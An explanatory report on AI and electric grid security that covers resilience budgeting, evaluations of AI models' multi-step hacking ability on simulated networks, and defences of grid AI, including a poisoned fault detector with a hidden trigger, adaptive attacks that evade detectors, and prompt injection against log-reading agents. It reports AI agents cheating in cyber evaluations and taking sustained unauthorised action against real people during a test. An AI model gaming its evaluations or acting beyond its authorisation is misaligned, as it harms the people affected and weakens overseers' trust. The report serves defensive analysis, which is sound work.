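
Some defences help a utility recover whatever caused the damage. Staff who can operate breakers by hand can restore power whether hackers have locked them out of the control system or a storm has destroyed its data links. A spare transformer can replace one that lightning, old age or gunfire has ruined. A restart plan sets out which plants can start without outside power and in what order they should re-energise the rest of the grid.

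Islanding, in which part of the network disconnects and runs on its own generators, can keep a hospital supplied while the surrounding grid is down. An island has fewer generators to absorb a sudden change in supply or demand, so its frequency is harder to control. It also needs controls that work locally, because home batteries that take all their instructions from a cloud platform may be useless if the island has lost its internet connection.

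These defences have to work during the emergency itself. Manual operation needs enough trained people, and flooded roads may prevent them from reaching substations. Spare transformers are little use if one hurricane damages far more equipment than they can replace.

Other defences protect against one danger and do nothing about another. Many control centres keep a duplicate of an important computer in case the first one breaks. Suppose each computer is out of action 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But if a fraction β of failures comes from a cause that affects both, the share of time when both are down is roughly

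β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

where p is the share of time when each one is down. With p at 1% and β at 10%, the result is about 0.11%, or 11 times as much. A second computer in another city helps against a hurricane. If it runs the same software, the same flaw or malicious update can disable both. A second copy of an AI model is no better, since it will make the same mistake when it receives the same unusual data.

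A backup with different software avoids this problem, but it costs more to build, and staff have to learn two systems. Shared weaknesses, such as a common phone network, can also be hard to find. US Energy Department officials say AI is helping them model how critical systems depend on each other, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

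Remote access helps utilities recover from storms but also makes attacks easier. Engineers can use it to check hundreds of sites and reroute power without driving to each one, and outside experts can help from another state. But hackers also used remote access to get into the Ukrainian and Polish systems. Utilities can reduce the risk by requiring more than a password and by keeping connections closed until someone needs them. These rules are hardest to follow during a storm, when many temporary workers need access quickly.

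### Dividing a fixed budget

A utility could compare these options by estimating how many customer-hours of outage each would prevent. For example, a hypothetical utility with a million customers has $10 million to spend. Each year it expects to lose 5 million customer-hours to storms and 1 million to equipment failures. It also estimates a 2% chance each year of an attack that would cause 25 million customer-hours of outage, which averages 0.5 million a year. The figures in the table are illustrative.

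| Option | Cost | Saved in storms | Saved in equipment failures | Saved in attacks | Total customer-hours saved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare transformers and restart drills | $6 million | 500,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 700,000 |
| Manual backup with different software | $4 million | 150,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 | 470,000 |
| Identical second control system | $4 million | 100,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
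| Remote access for repairs | $4 million | 400,000 | 150,000 | −250,000 | 300,000 |

If the savings from each measure can be added together, the best choice is to combine the spare transformers and drills with the manual backup, which would save 1.17 million customer-hours a year. A utility that ignored attacks would choose remote access instead of the manual backup, because remote access saves more in storms and equipment failures.

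The two choices are equally good when the chance of an attack is about 1.2% a year, or one attack every 80 years. If a quarter of attacks coincided with a storm and those attacks did three times as much damage, the break-even point would fall to about 0.8%, or one every 120 years. A utility that has gone twenty years without a successful attack still cannot know whether its risk is above or below the break-even point. If stricter logins halved the added risk of remote access at no extra cost, and attacks did not coincide with storms, remote access would remain the better choice until the chance of an attack reached about 1.7% a year.

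With these figures, the best package includes the spare transformers and restart drills no matter how likely an attack is. The utility can therefore pay for them first and spend its time on the harder decision of how much remote access to allow.

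## How capable AI attackers are and how large an attack could be

Skilled hackers carried out the attacks on grids in Ukraine and Poland, and some of them spent months inside a network first. AI could let less skilled groups do the same, or let skilled groups attack more places at once. During 2026, AI models went from completing one or two steps of a simulated industrial attack to completing some simulated attacks without human help. But most of the test networks had no defenders, and attackers would have to succeed at dozens or hundreds of sites to cause the largest blackouts in published scenarios.

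### Planning an attack

The cybersecurity company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that the models received information about possible targets and had to work out the steps towards a given goal. The researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete plan.

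Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Three others, which the researchers considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. If the attempts were divided evenly, each model made 252, which is too many for chance to explain the gap.

Frenos did not name the models, and the figures are hard to reconcile with Sabin's statement that top-tier frontier models are the ones good at this. The best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, scored 36.2%. The three models that scored about 90% must therefore be closed, which means people can use them only through the developer or its partners. The lower-scoring frontier models may have refused some requests, in which case their scores partly measure their safeguards.

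An attack plan can look complete and still fail when carried out because of one wrong assumption about the target. Frenos also sells security, so it benefits when customers worry. However, the researchers gave the models only simple tools, and a co-founder of Frenos told reporters that better tools could have raised the scores.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with no security products to sell, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to complete a chain of steps. One range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network and has 32 steps, while another, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system and has seven.

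*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On the corporate range, with each model limited to 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 to 9.8 over that period. On the industrial range, even the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps and never got past the third step.

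The results improved quickly after that:

| AISI's report, 2026 | Model | Corporate range completed | Industrial range completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The model's April failure on the industrial range is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

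Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the rate is 30%, an attacker who can try five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. But on a real network, each failed attempt might alert the defenders. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the office and research network of a fictional company, not a grid. The model has to take administrative control of the research systems, and the designers planted no route for it to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models devised new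 techniques and built some of their own tools.

This matters for grids because the hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 reached the SCADA systems through office networks. But Zero Energy was easier to attack than a well-defended company. It had no security staff to respond, though its computers had automatic protection, and one of the usual Windows defences was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a more direct way in than AISI intended. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the test measured their capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

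### From the network to the machinery

Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, tested AI agents on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised device at the network's edge, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They also moved physical equipment in the laboratory, though this falls far short of causing a blackout.

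Researchers at the security company Forescout had more trouble when they used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of industrial controller to another. The work took hours and hundreds of dollars and left the controller unusable, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*. That would be a failure for an attacker trying to control the equipment, but a success for one trying to wreck it, like the hackers at the Polish wind and solar farms.

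Lack of knowledge about the machinery seems to limit real attackers more than lack of access does. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and those attackers stood out for how well they understood it. In one case, an intruder at an Israeli food producer changed valve settings in the refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

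A language model could supply some of the missing knowledge. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attack on a Mexican water utility in which the attacker's AI model picked out a server as a likely gateway to the control systems, although nobody had given it any industrial context. The model read the manufacturer's documentation and then tried large numbers of passwords. There is no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

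US agencies don't consider this an isolated case. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports that CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and others warned in an August advisory that attackers were using AI to write scripts targeting a common type of industrial controller. Energy was among the sectors at risk. The warning is good evidence that attackers use AI, but weaker evidence that their attacks depend on it, since hackers broke into poorly protected controllers before they had AI.

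### How quickly the capability grows and spreads

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. AISI's later results have made that conclusion outdated, at least for networks without human defenders.

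AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to every 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the earlier rate and 5.9-fold at the later one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and that AISI's tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours, had become too easy to measure the two models properly.

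How soon ordinary criminals get these abilities depends largely on open-weight models. A developer can monitor a closed model's users and cut them off, but cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Results that month for Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, are consistent with a short lag. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on the corporate range, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the range once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

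If the gap stayed at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would match the December results on Zero Energy between April and July 2027. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the latest jumps.

AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may overstate what models can do. AISI has also disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test. A similar incident on a grid would be hard to classify as either a threat or a hazard, because the harm could come from an agent that no human had told to attack.

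### How large the worst scenarios are

In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's published *Business Blackout*, one of the best-known estimates of how much an extreme attack could cost. In its scenario, malware damages generators and leaves 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. The cost to the economy ranges from $243 billion to more than $1 trillion.

In GovAI's scenario, a week-long blackout for 100 million people causes $100 billion in damage, or only $1,000 per person. At the same daily rate, all 93 million people in the Lloyd's scenario would have to lose power for 18 to 75 days to produce the damage it estimates. Much of the difference probably comes from longer repairs and from losses that spread to businesses outside the blackout. Neither figure accounts for how likely such an attack is.

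The estimates are also not fully independent. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, a forum post, adds AI to the Lloyd's scenario and describes three attacks that might each cause around $100 billion or more in damage. Its author calls the conclusions tentative and thanks Matthew van der Merwe for his help. Van der Merwe wrote GovAI's July 2026 report, according to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page.

GovAI says its scenario is about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Counting person-hours without power is one way to check this. In the scenario, 100 million people lose power for 168 hours, or 16.8 billion person-hours.

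| Event | Person-hours without power | How many times larger GovAI's scenario is |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine 2015, if 230,000 people lost power for 1 hour | 0.23 million | 73,000 |
| Ukraine 2015, if 230,000 customers lost power for 6 hours | 3.5 million | 4,900 |
| Kyiv 2016 | About 0.7 million | 24,000 |
| Hurricane Ida in Louisiana, 2021 | 420 million | 40 |
| North America, 2003 | 500 million | 34 |

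The table assumes 2.5 people per customer and uses the ten-hour average given earlier for the 2003 blackout and a fifth of Kyiv's roughly 3 million residents. The figures support GovAI's ratio, although nobody has published the number of customers affected by the October 2022 attack in Ukraine. Even Ida and the 2003 blackout, in the last two rows, were far smaller than the scenario.

An attack causing $10 billion of damage is much more plausible than one causing $100 billion. At the same cost per person, it would require cutting power to 10 million people for a week or 70 million for a day. The 2003 blackout cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. GovAI considers attacks of this size qualitatively easier and suggests that they may be a better guide to when an AI model needs extra safeguards.

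GovAI gives two further reasons for not basing costly precautions on the $100 billion case. First, an AI system that let low-skilled groups carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious dangers in other fields. Second, the most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation restrains them. That fear gives little protection to a country already at war, as Ukraine's experience shows.

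### Why coordination is the main obstacle

GovAI examined two ways to cause a blackout on this scale. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or start a cascading blackout and keep operators from restoring power. GovAI found no single technical problem that AI could solve to make either attack possible. The main constraint was the capacity to combine many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

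A simple calculation shows how much this constraint matters. Suppose an attack causes a long blackout only if it succeeds at 40 or more of 50 sites, and the sites' outcomes are independent.

| Chance of success at each site | Chance of success at 40 or more |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 90% | 99% |

An attacker who usually succeeds at one site could therefore be almost certain to fail at the larger task, but a modest gain in reliability could change that. AI might provide that gain without a breakthrough in any one skill.

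But if the sites share a flaw that an attacker can exploit either everywhere or nowhere, a 60% chance of success at one site means a 60% chance of success at all 50. Identical inverters or a common AI platform can therefore reduce the coordination an attacker needs.

AI agents are also cheap to copy. A hundred runs at the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would total about $17,000. But the attacker would have to know which combination of sites would bring down the grid and stay hidden at every site until the chosen moment. AISI's ranges do not test any of this, because each run attacks a single network.

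### Models that multiply the risk factors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to turn test scores into estimates of harm. They built models of nine types of cyberattack, including one in which a highly capable group disrupts infrastructure. In outline, the expected damage per year is

N × A × p × D

Here N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes per year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and D is the damage from a success. For example, if ten groups each try once every two years, and each attempt has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI doubled all four factors, the expected loss would rise 16-fold, to $1.6 billion a year.

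An attack has several steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of seven steps succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. Raising each step's success rate to 70% raises the attack's to 8%, so a moderate improvement at every step makes the attack about ten times as likely to succeed.

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, using past cases and intelligence on hackers. One expert reviewed each baseline. It was harder to estimate how the factors change as AI models score better on two hacking benchmarks. No data exist on this, so the researchers relied on judgement. For one of the nine risk models, nine experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. The researchers also had language models simulate experts to produce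 estimates on a larger scale, and one person checked those for implausible values.

The language models' probability estimates were close to the experts', but the models often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. The experts also disagreed with each other most about quantities. A computer simulation then drew many random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total damage. That range reflects the experts' uncertainty but does not correct for mistakes they share. If each of the four factors could independently be three times too high or too low, their product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine, or by a factor of 81 if all four errors were in the same direction.

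AI available at the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine models, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase across them. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their method is also limited because a benchmark cannot measure further progress once AI solves all of its problems.

Such a model is mainly useful to a utility for finding exactly where people disagree about the risk. Two people whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 50 may agree on the number of attackers and the damage, but disagree on how often an attack would get past the defences, which they could test.

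### What would settle the disagreement

A sceptic and an alarmed observer can read the same evidence very differently.

| Evidence | Sceptical reading | Alarmed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frenos's planning tests | A plan has met no resistance | Three models already plan reliably with simple tools |
| AISI's ranges | No human defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms | Failure turned into full completion within months |
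| Work on industrial equipment | Forescout's attempt was slow and ruined the device | Booz Allen's agents reached the controls in minutes, and ruining a device can be the aim |
| Past attacks on grids | Short outages, which supports Johansmeyer's scepticism | The attackers lacked today's AI |
| The $100 billion scenario | Requires coordination far beyond any known attack | Agents are cheap to copy, and shared weaknesses reduce the need for coordination |

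Alarm is better supported than scepticism when it comes to AI models breaking into networks, because this is where they have improved fastest and independent testers have measured their progress. There is more reason to be sceptical about large blackouts, since no published test comes close to attacking many defended sites at once and keeping the power off. Defenders can also use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

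Better tests could narrow the gap. AISI could add security staff to its ranges and end a run when they detect the agent. A laboratory could connect real controllers to a simulated grid with working relays and operators, then measure customer-hours of lost power instead of whether a machine moved. A test of coordination could require agents to attack 20 differently configured substations and act at all of them at the same moment. If success fell sharply with each of these changes, the sceptics would have the better case.

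Real incidents will also provide evidence, but slowly. Suppose low-skilled groups would carry out one damaging grid attack every ten years under the sceptical reading, and one a year under the alarmed reading. One year without such an attack would favour the sceptical reading by only about 2.5 to 1, and three years by 15 to 1. At least one attack in the first year would favour the alarmed reading by nearly 7 to 1. These odds assume that investigators recognise an attack when it happens, but at the smaller Polish heat plant that took them more than three months.

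## How well defences of grid AI work in tests

AI dispatch systems have several defences against attackers who try to mislead them, from network barriers to limits on what the model can command. In laboratory tests, recent detectors catch most attacks not designed to evade them, but do much worse when the attacker adapts. Most published results come from simulated grids.

### The guidance from CISA and its partners

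Nine security agencies from seven countries published joint advice in December 2025, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Staff should know how AI can fail, who is responsible for its security at each stage of its life, and how to run the equipment without it.
2. **Consider AI use in the OT domain.** A company should check whether an established tool would do the job before it buys an AI one. It should also protect its data and make vendors disclose where their products contain AI.
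3. **Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks.** Managers should assign responsibility for the AI, include it in existing security audits, and test it away from live equipment first.
4. **Embed oversight and failsafe practices.** People should monitor the AI and take part in critical decisions, and the company should plan for the AI to fail.

CISA's advice is voluntary and contains no test results. Its firmest position is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. CISA also acknowledges that international AI standards mostly suit office IT. A utility that wants to prove its AI is safe enough for a control room therefore has little to measure it against.

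### Network separation and access control

Utilities try to keep attackers out by separating the OT network from office computers and the internet. CISA recommends that the OT network push data out to an AI system, so the AI never needs standing access to that network. An attacker who takes over the AI then has no open connection from it to the controls.

This works well for a tool that only reads data, such as one that predicts which transformers will fail. An AI dispatch system also has to send its forecasts back to the control room. The utility can limit what it accepts in return, for example to a list of numbers in a fixed format, but those numbers can still be false.

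Access control determines who can log in and what each user can change. A second login step would have made the 2025 attack on Polish wind and solar farms harder. CISA says an AI system should have its own identity in the logs, so investigators can tell its actions from those of staff. It also advises buyers to ask whether a product can run without a constant connection to the vendor, and to keep the ability to switch off AI features.

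Neither defence stops false data that arrives through a permitted route, such as a weather feed or a hacked meter. Systems that are nominally separate can also be connected in practice, as they were at the smaller Polish heat plant.

### Training data and model files

A utility can protect a model file by storing its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so software can recalculate it before loading the model and compare it with the stored one. This reveals changes made after the utility stored the hash, but not a flaw that was already in the model when it arrived.

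A backdoor planted in a model's training data can be hard to find by testing. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, poisoned the training data of a model that detects voltage faults on a simulated 123-bus distribution grid. The poisoned model classified faults as normal operation when its input contained a hidden pattern, and otherwise behaved normally. Its accuracy on clean data was 84%, compared with 87% for an unpoisoned model. A buyer without an unpoisoned model to compare it with would have little reason to suspect tampering.

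The attack began to work when 10% of the training data was poisoned, and worked better as that share rose. The researchers assumed that the attacker could also influence the training process. That would be difficult for an outsider but easier for a dishonest supplier or someone who had hacked one. The attacker must also add the pattern to the live data, so checks on live inputs give defenders a second chance to stop the attack.

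Utilities can restrict who can edit training data, keep old copies and record where each part came from. These measures don't help if a meter's readings were already false when the utility recorded them. CISA warns that a trained model may retain traces of measurements that the utility would otherwise have deleted, so a stolen model may reveal how the grid operates.

### Checking live inputs

A detector can find an attack only if the data it reads contains some sign of it. Messages on a grid's control network have a header, which gives the sender, destination and type, and a body, which carries the measurement or command. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that could not read the bodies on recorded traffic from real and virtual substations. The detector caught 87% to 98% of attacks that changed the pattern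 of communication, but only 11% to 35% of those that changed the values inside messages.

A detector that reads grid measurements can check them against physics, usually with the residual test, but false data injection can pass that test. Hoque and colleagues trained three versions of a detector for a simulated 14-bus grid, one on network data, one on residuals and one on both. All three missed a carefully built false data injection because it left no trace in either the network data or the residuals.

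Software can also check whether the estimated state of the grid is plausible, even when that state is consistent with every reading. Loads affect the whole network through the same physics, so normal states follow a few patterns. On a simulated 118-bus grid, 235 numbers described the state, but eight patterns were enough to model its normal variation. Hoque and colleagues compared a test that looks for departures from these patterns with one that looks for sudden changes. They simulated 50 attacks at each of several speeds, and each attack gradually shifted one part of the estimated state.

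The pattern test detected every attack that moved a voltage angle by 0.05 degrees or more per step. At 0.02 degrees per step, it detected 48% of attacks, and the test for sudden changes detected 14%. The 14% rate is barely better than chance, because that test also raised an alarm in 6.7% of runs without an attack. An attacker can evade the pattern test by choosing a false state that looks like a normal one, but this requires coordinated changes at several buses.

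Independent sensors force an attacker to falsify readings from more equipment. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other instruments or even their own senses. To detect tampering after state estimation, Zaboli and Hong had a generative AI model inspect images of the operators' screens. They added markers for switch positions and flow directions because such models often misread diagrams. The model found inconsistencies on a 14-bus test grid.

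### Repairing attacked forecasts

Rejecting suspicious data protects a forecasting model but may leave the control room without a forecast. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that tries to repair the data instead. Six small models each examine different evidence, such as the time of day or how well the forecasting model predicts the latest readings from earlier ones. A coordinating model then accepts or rejects the data. The researchers trained all seven together, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and slow decisions.

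When the system rejects data, it looks for the most similar period in the same customer's clean history. It uses that period to decide how strongly to smooth rapid fluctuations in the rejected data. If no past period is similar enough, it makes no repair and instead uses a persistence forecast, which assumes that recent demand will continue.

The tests used three sets of real hourly electricity data and two kinds of simulated attack. The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of attacks caught):

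F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best version scored between 0.92 and 1.00 across the six combinations of data and attack. Other versions scored as low as 0.78, and a commercial anomaly detector never scored above 0.32.

Repair worked best in ordinary conditions:

| Condition | Rejected data it attempted to repair | Input error removed | Repairs that made the forecast worse |
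|---|---|---|---|
| Same season as the stored history | 94% | 62% | 2.1% |
| Different season | 73% | 43% | 8.4% |
| Rare events | 55% | 29% | 9.7% |

The repair was therefore weakest in the unusual conditions when a grid has the least spare capacity. The percentages also don't show how much error remained. On the researchers' scale, replacing every reading with the period's average would give an error of 1. In one combination, the attack produced an error of 2.42 and the repair reduced it to 1.58, so the repaired data was still less accurate than using the average throughout. The same was true in the other five combinations. Forecasts recovered better, and in the combination with the 2.42 error, one model's forecast error fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

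Errors this large suggest the attacks were fairly easy to spot, which would help explain the high detection scores. One attack method targets the forecasting model and the other generates realistic anomalies, but neither was designed to evade the detector. Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and at most 14.5. That is within a 16-millisecond limit for some substation messages, but such speed has little benefit for data that arrives hourly.

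Shi and colleagues also used a language-model agent, Claude Code, to search the logs of a simulated grid for attacks. The agent had to cite a log entry for each alert, and software discarded any alert whose citation did not match the log. The agent found 14 of 18 attacks in 30 days of logs and raised 5 false alerts. A set of fixed rules found 11 attacks and raised 8 false alerts. With only 18 attacks, the agent's true detection rate could be from about 52% to 94%. The agent missed two of the four attacks that gradually altered measurements, the kind most relevant to dispatch.

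### Locating an attack

Operators need to know where an attack is before they can isolate the affected equipment. C2E2, a tool that Sandia National Laboratories is developing for the US Energy Department, is meant to locate attacks automatically. It describes the grid's measurements, network traffic and connections as text. A language model converts this text into numbers that capture how the components relate, and a conventional classifier uses them to estimate whether there is an attack and where.

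According to Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on*, C2E2 takes a few hours and reaches 95% accuracy, while the team's earlier method needed two months of manual data preparation and reached 85%. Sandia National Laboratories' *Using words to look for glitches* describes an experiment with the method underlying C2E2. The experiment simulated an attack on the voltage controls of solar inverters, using a 123-bus model with 45 rooftop solar systems and 19 electric vehicles.

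An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without separate rates for missed attacks and false alarms. If one check in 1,000 coincided with an attack, a tool that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. The language model may also invent data, which could hide a real attack or make one appear where there is none. Sandia plans to study this next.

The lead researcher on the C2E2 project told Sandia Lab News that a test with a utility was still to come, so the 95% is a laboratory result. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) nevertheless describes C2E2 as already "enabling utility operators to secure the grid".

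An older Sandia detector has gone further in testing. It is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data, so it needs no examples of attacks. It raises an alarm when it cannot reproduce its input. Sandia Lab News' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence* reports that the team tested it on an emulated grid, then on real hardware connected to a simulation, and then at a solar farm in New Mexico. The article gives no detection or false-alarm rates from the farm. Even a long field trial would mainly measure false alarms, unless someone staged attacks during it.

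### The false-alarm problem

A detector that checks a SCADA scan every four seconds makes 21,600 checks a day. If 0.1% of checks on normal data raise a false alarm, operators get about 22 false alarms a day, or nearly 8,000 a year. If there is one real attack in that year, almost every alarm is false.

Investigating 22 alarms a day at 20 minutes each would take one person more than seven hours. Staff would soon come to assume that alarms are false and might dismiss a real one. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It advises companies to compare the number of false alarms they expect with the number of real events.

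Published detectors often have false-alarm rates above 0.1%. A detector that Hoque and colleagues tested on network traffic gave a false alarm in 2.4% of two-minute periods, or about 17 a day. The best forecast detector from Shi and colleagues wrongly rejected 2.2% of clean data. At that rate, one hourly forecast would produce a false alarm about every two days, and separate hourly forecasts for 1,000 customers would produce over 500 a day.

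A less sensitive detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Suppose a detector's score on normal data follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises the score by 4. With the alarm threshold at 3.09, the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and the detector catches 82% of attacks. To get one false alarm a month, the utility would have to raise the threshold to about 4.67, and the detector would then catch only 25% of attacks.

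Combining evidence from two detectors can work better. Suppose one scan in a million coincides with an attack, equivalent to a one-minute attack every two years. One detector monitors the network and the other monitors the measurements. They detect attacks independently, and each catches 90% of attacks and has a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms | Attacks caught, per scan | Chance that an alarm is real |
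|---|---|---|---|
| One detector is enough, and there is only one | 22 a day | 90% | 0.09% |
| Both must agree, and their errors are independent | 1 every 46 days | 81% | 45% |
| Both must agree, but a tenth of their false alarms have a shared cause | 2 a day | 81% | 0.8% |

The last row is more realistic because a storm or a failed communication link can disturb both kinds of data at once. Waiting for several consecutive alarms has the same weakness, since a broken sensor gives the wrong reading on every scan. Requiring both kinds of data to agree also makes the utility ignore any attack that appears in only one of them.

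A detector can avoid that last problem by weighing network data and physical measurements together instead of requiring a separate alarm from each. When Hoque and colleagues did this with recordings of five kinds of attack, the average F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.85 for network data alone and 0.77 for physical measurements alone.

Utilities can also reduce the harm from false alarms by choosing a mild response. In ordinary conditions, the repair system that Shi and colleagues built changed clean data by only about 0.6%, so wrongly rejecting some of it would do little harm. An alarm that automatically disconnected a power plant would need to be right far more often.

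### Attackers who adapt

Ordinary tests can exaggerate a detector's performance even if the attacker does nothing clever. Hoque and colleagues got the score of 0.96 by shuffling 1,529 half-second recordings and dividing them between training and testing. Neighbouring recordings are nearly identical, so the training set contained close copies of many test cases. Training the detector only on earlier recordings and testing it on later ones lowered its score to 0.88 on average and 0.80 in one strict test. The scores of four other kinds of model also fell, by 0.05 to 0.12.

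Even the lower scores may be too high. Each type of attack came from a separate recording session, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise the session instead of the attack.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who could query the detector and adjust the data in response. Changing the physical measurements by up to a tenth of their usual variation cut the score to 0.67, and changing the network data as well cut it to 0.34. The researchers edited the detector's inputs directly, without requiring the values to obey the laws of physics, so the results show a worst case, not what a real attacker could achieve.

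A more realistic test on the 14-bus grid limited the attacker to false measurements consistent with a linear model of the power flows. It also left some lines without meters, which gave the attacker more freedom. The detector had an average F1 score of 0.89 on ordinary test data but caught only 26% of attacks adapted to it.

Robust training aims to reduce this weakness by adding such attacks to the training data. It raised the share of adaptive attacks caught to 53%, but the score on ordinary data fell to 0.84, and an attacker could look for new attacks after the retraining. Hoque and colleagues also tried randomised smoothing, in which the detector classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and takes a majority vote. Smoothing makes a small malicious change less likely to alter the result, but it too restored only part of the lost performance. Formal verification can give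 a guarantee, but only for a limited range of inputs.

Some developers now test detectors by attacking them before utilities use them. NLR's *Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* describes exercises on a simulated network in which staff at the US energy laboratory attack AI models meant to protect groups of distributed energy resources. It does not include success rates.

### Whether AI detectors add to the danger

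Adding a learned detector gives attackers another target, which they can poison, deceive or use as a way in. Jean and Kuniyilh poisoned a fault detector, which then concealed the faults it was meant to find. A language model that reads logs is also open to prompt injection. Shi and colleagues list forged logs among the threats to their system, but their tests of damaged logs covered only missing lines, random noise and cut-off files. With a quarter of the log missing, their agent caught 67% of attacks instead of 78%.

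The seriousness of this objection depends on what the detector can do. If it receives a one-way copy of the data and can only send alerts, an attacker who silences it leaves the utility with the defences it had before the detector was installed. The utility is worse off only if it has since dropped older checks or its staff have stopped looking for problems themselves. An attacker could still waste staff time by flooding the utility with false alarms.

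A detector that can act is more dangerous than one that only raises alarms, because an attacker could provoke it into cutting off customers or rejecting good data. Developers are moving towards detectors that can act. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes CyPhyAI, a project that will choose responses to attacks and either recommend them or carry them out automatically. Automatic responses may be necessary against fast attacks, but they also allow a mistaken or manipulated alarm to have physical effects.

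### Limits on what a model may command

A simple program between the model and the equipment can reject any set-point outside a plant's normal range or any change that is too fast. It works the same way whether a hacker, a storm or a software error caused the bad command. CISA advises limiting AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can grow before operators notice them.

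Limits on individual devices do not stop many small changes from adding up. A thousand batteries that each stay within a 2 MW range can together shift 2,000 MW. If the utility also limited the total change to 200 MW every five minutes, the full shift would take at least 45 minutes, giving operators time to intervene. That limit would also stop the batteries from helping quickly when a power plant failed, so the utility would need an emergency exception, which an attacker might try to trigger.

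A limit that depends on live data, like any physics check, also fails when that data is false.

### Cutting off customers to stop an attack

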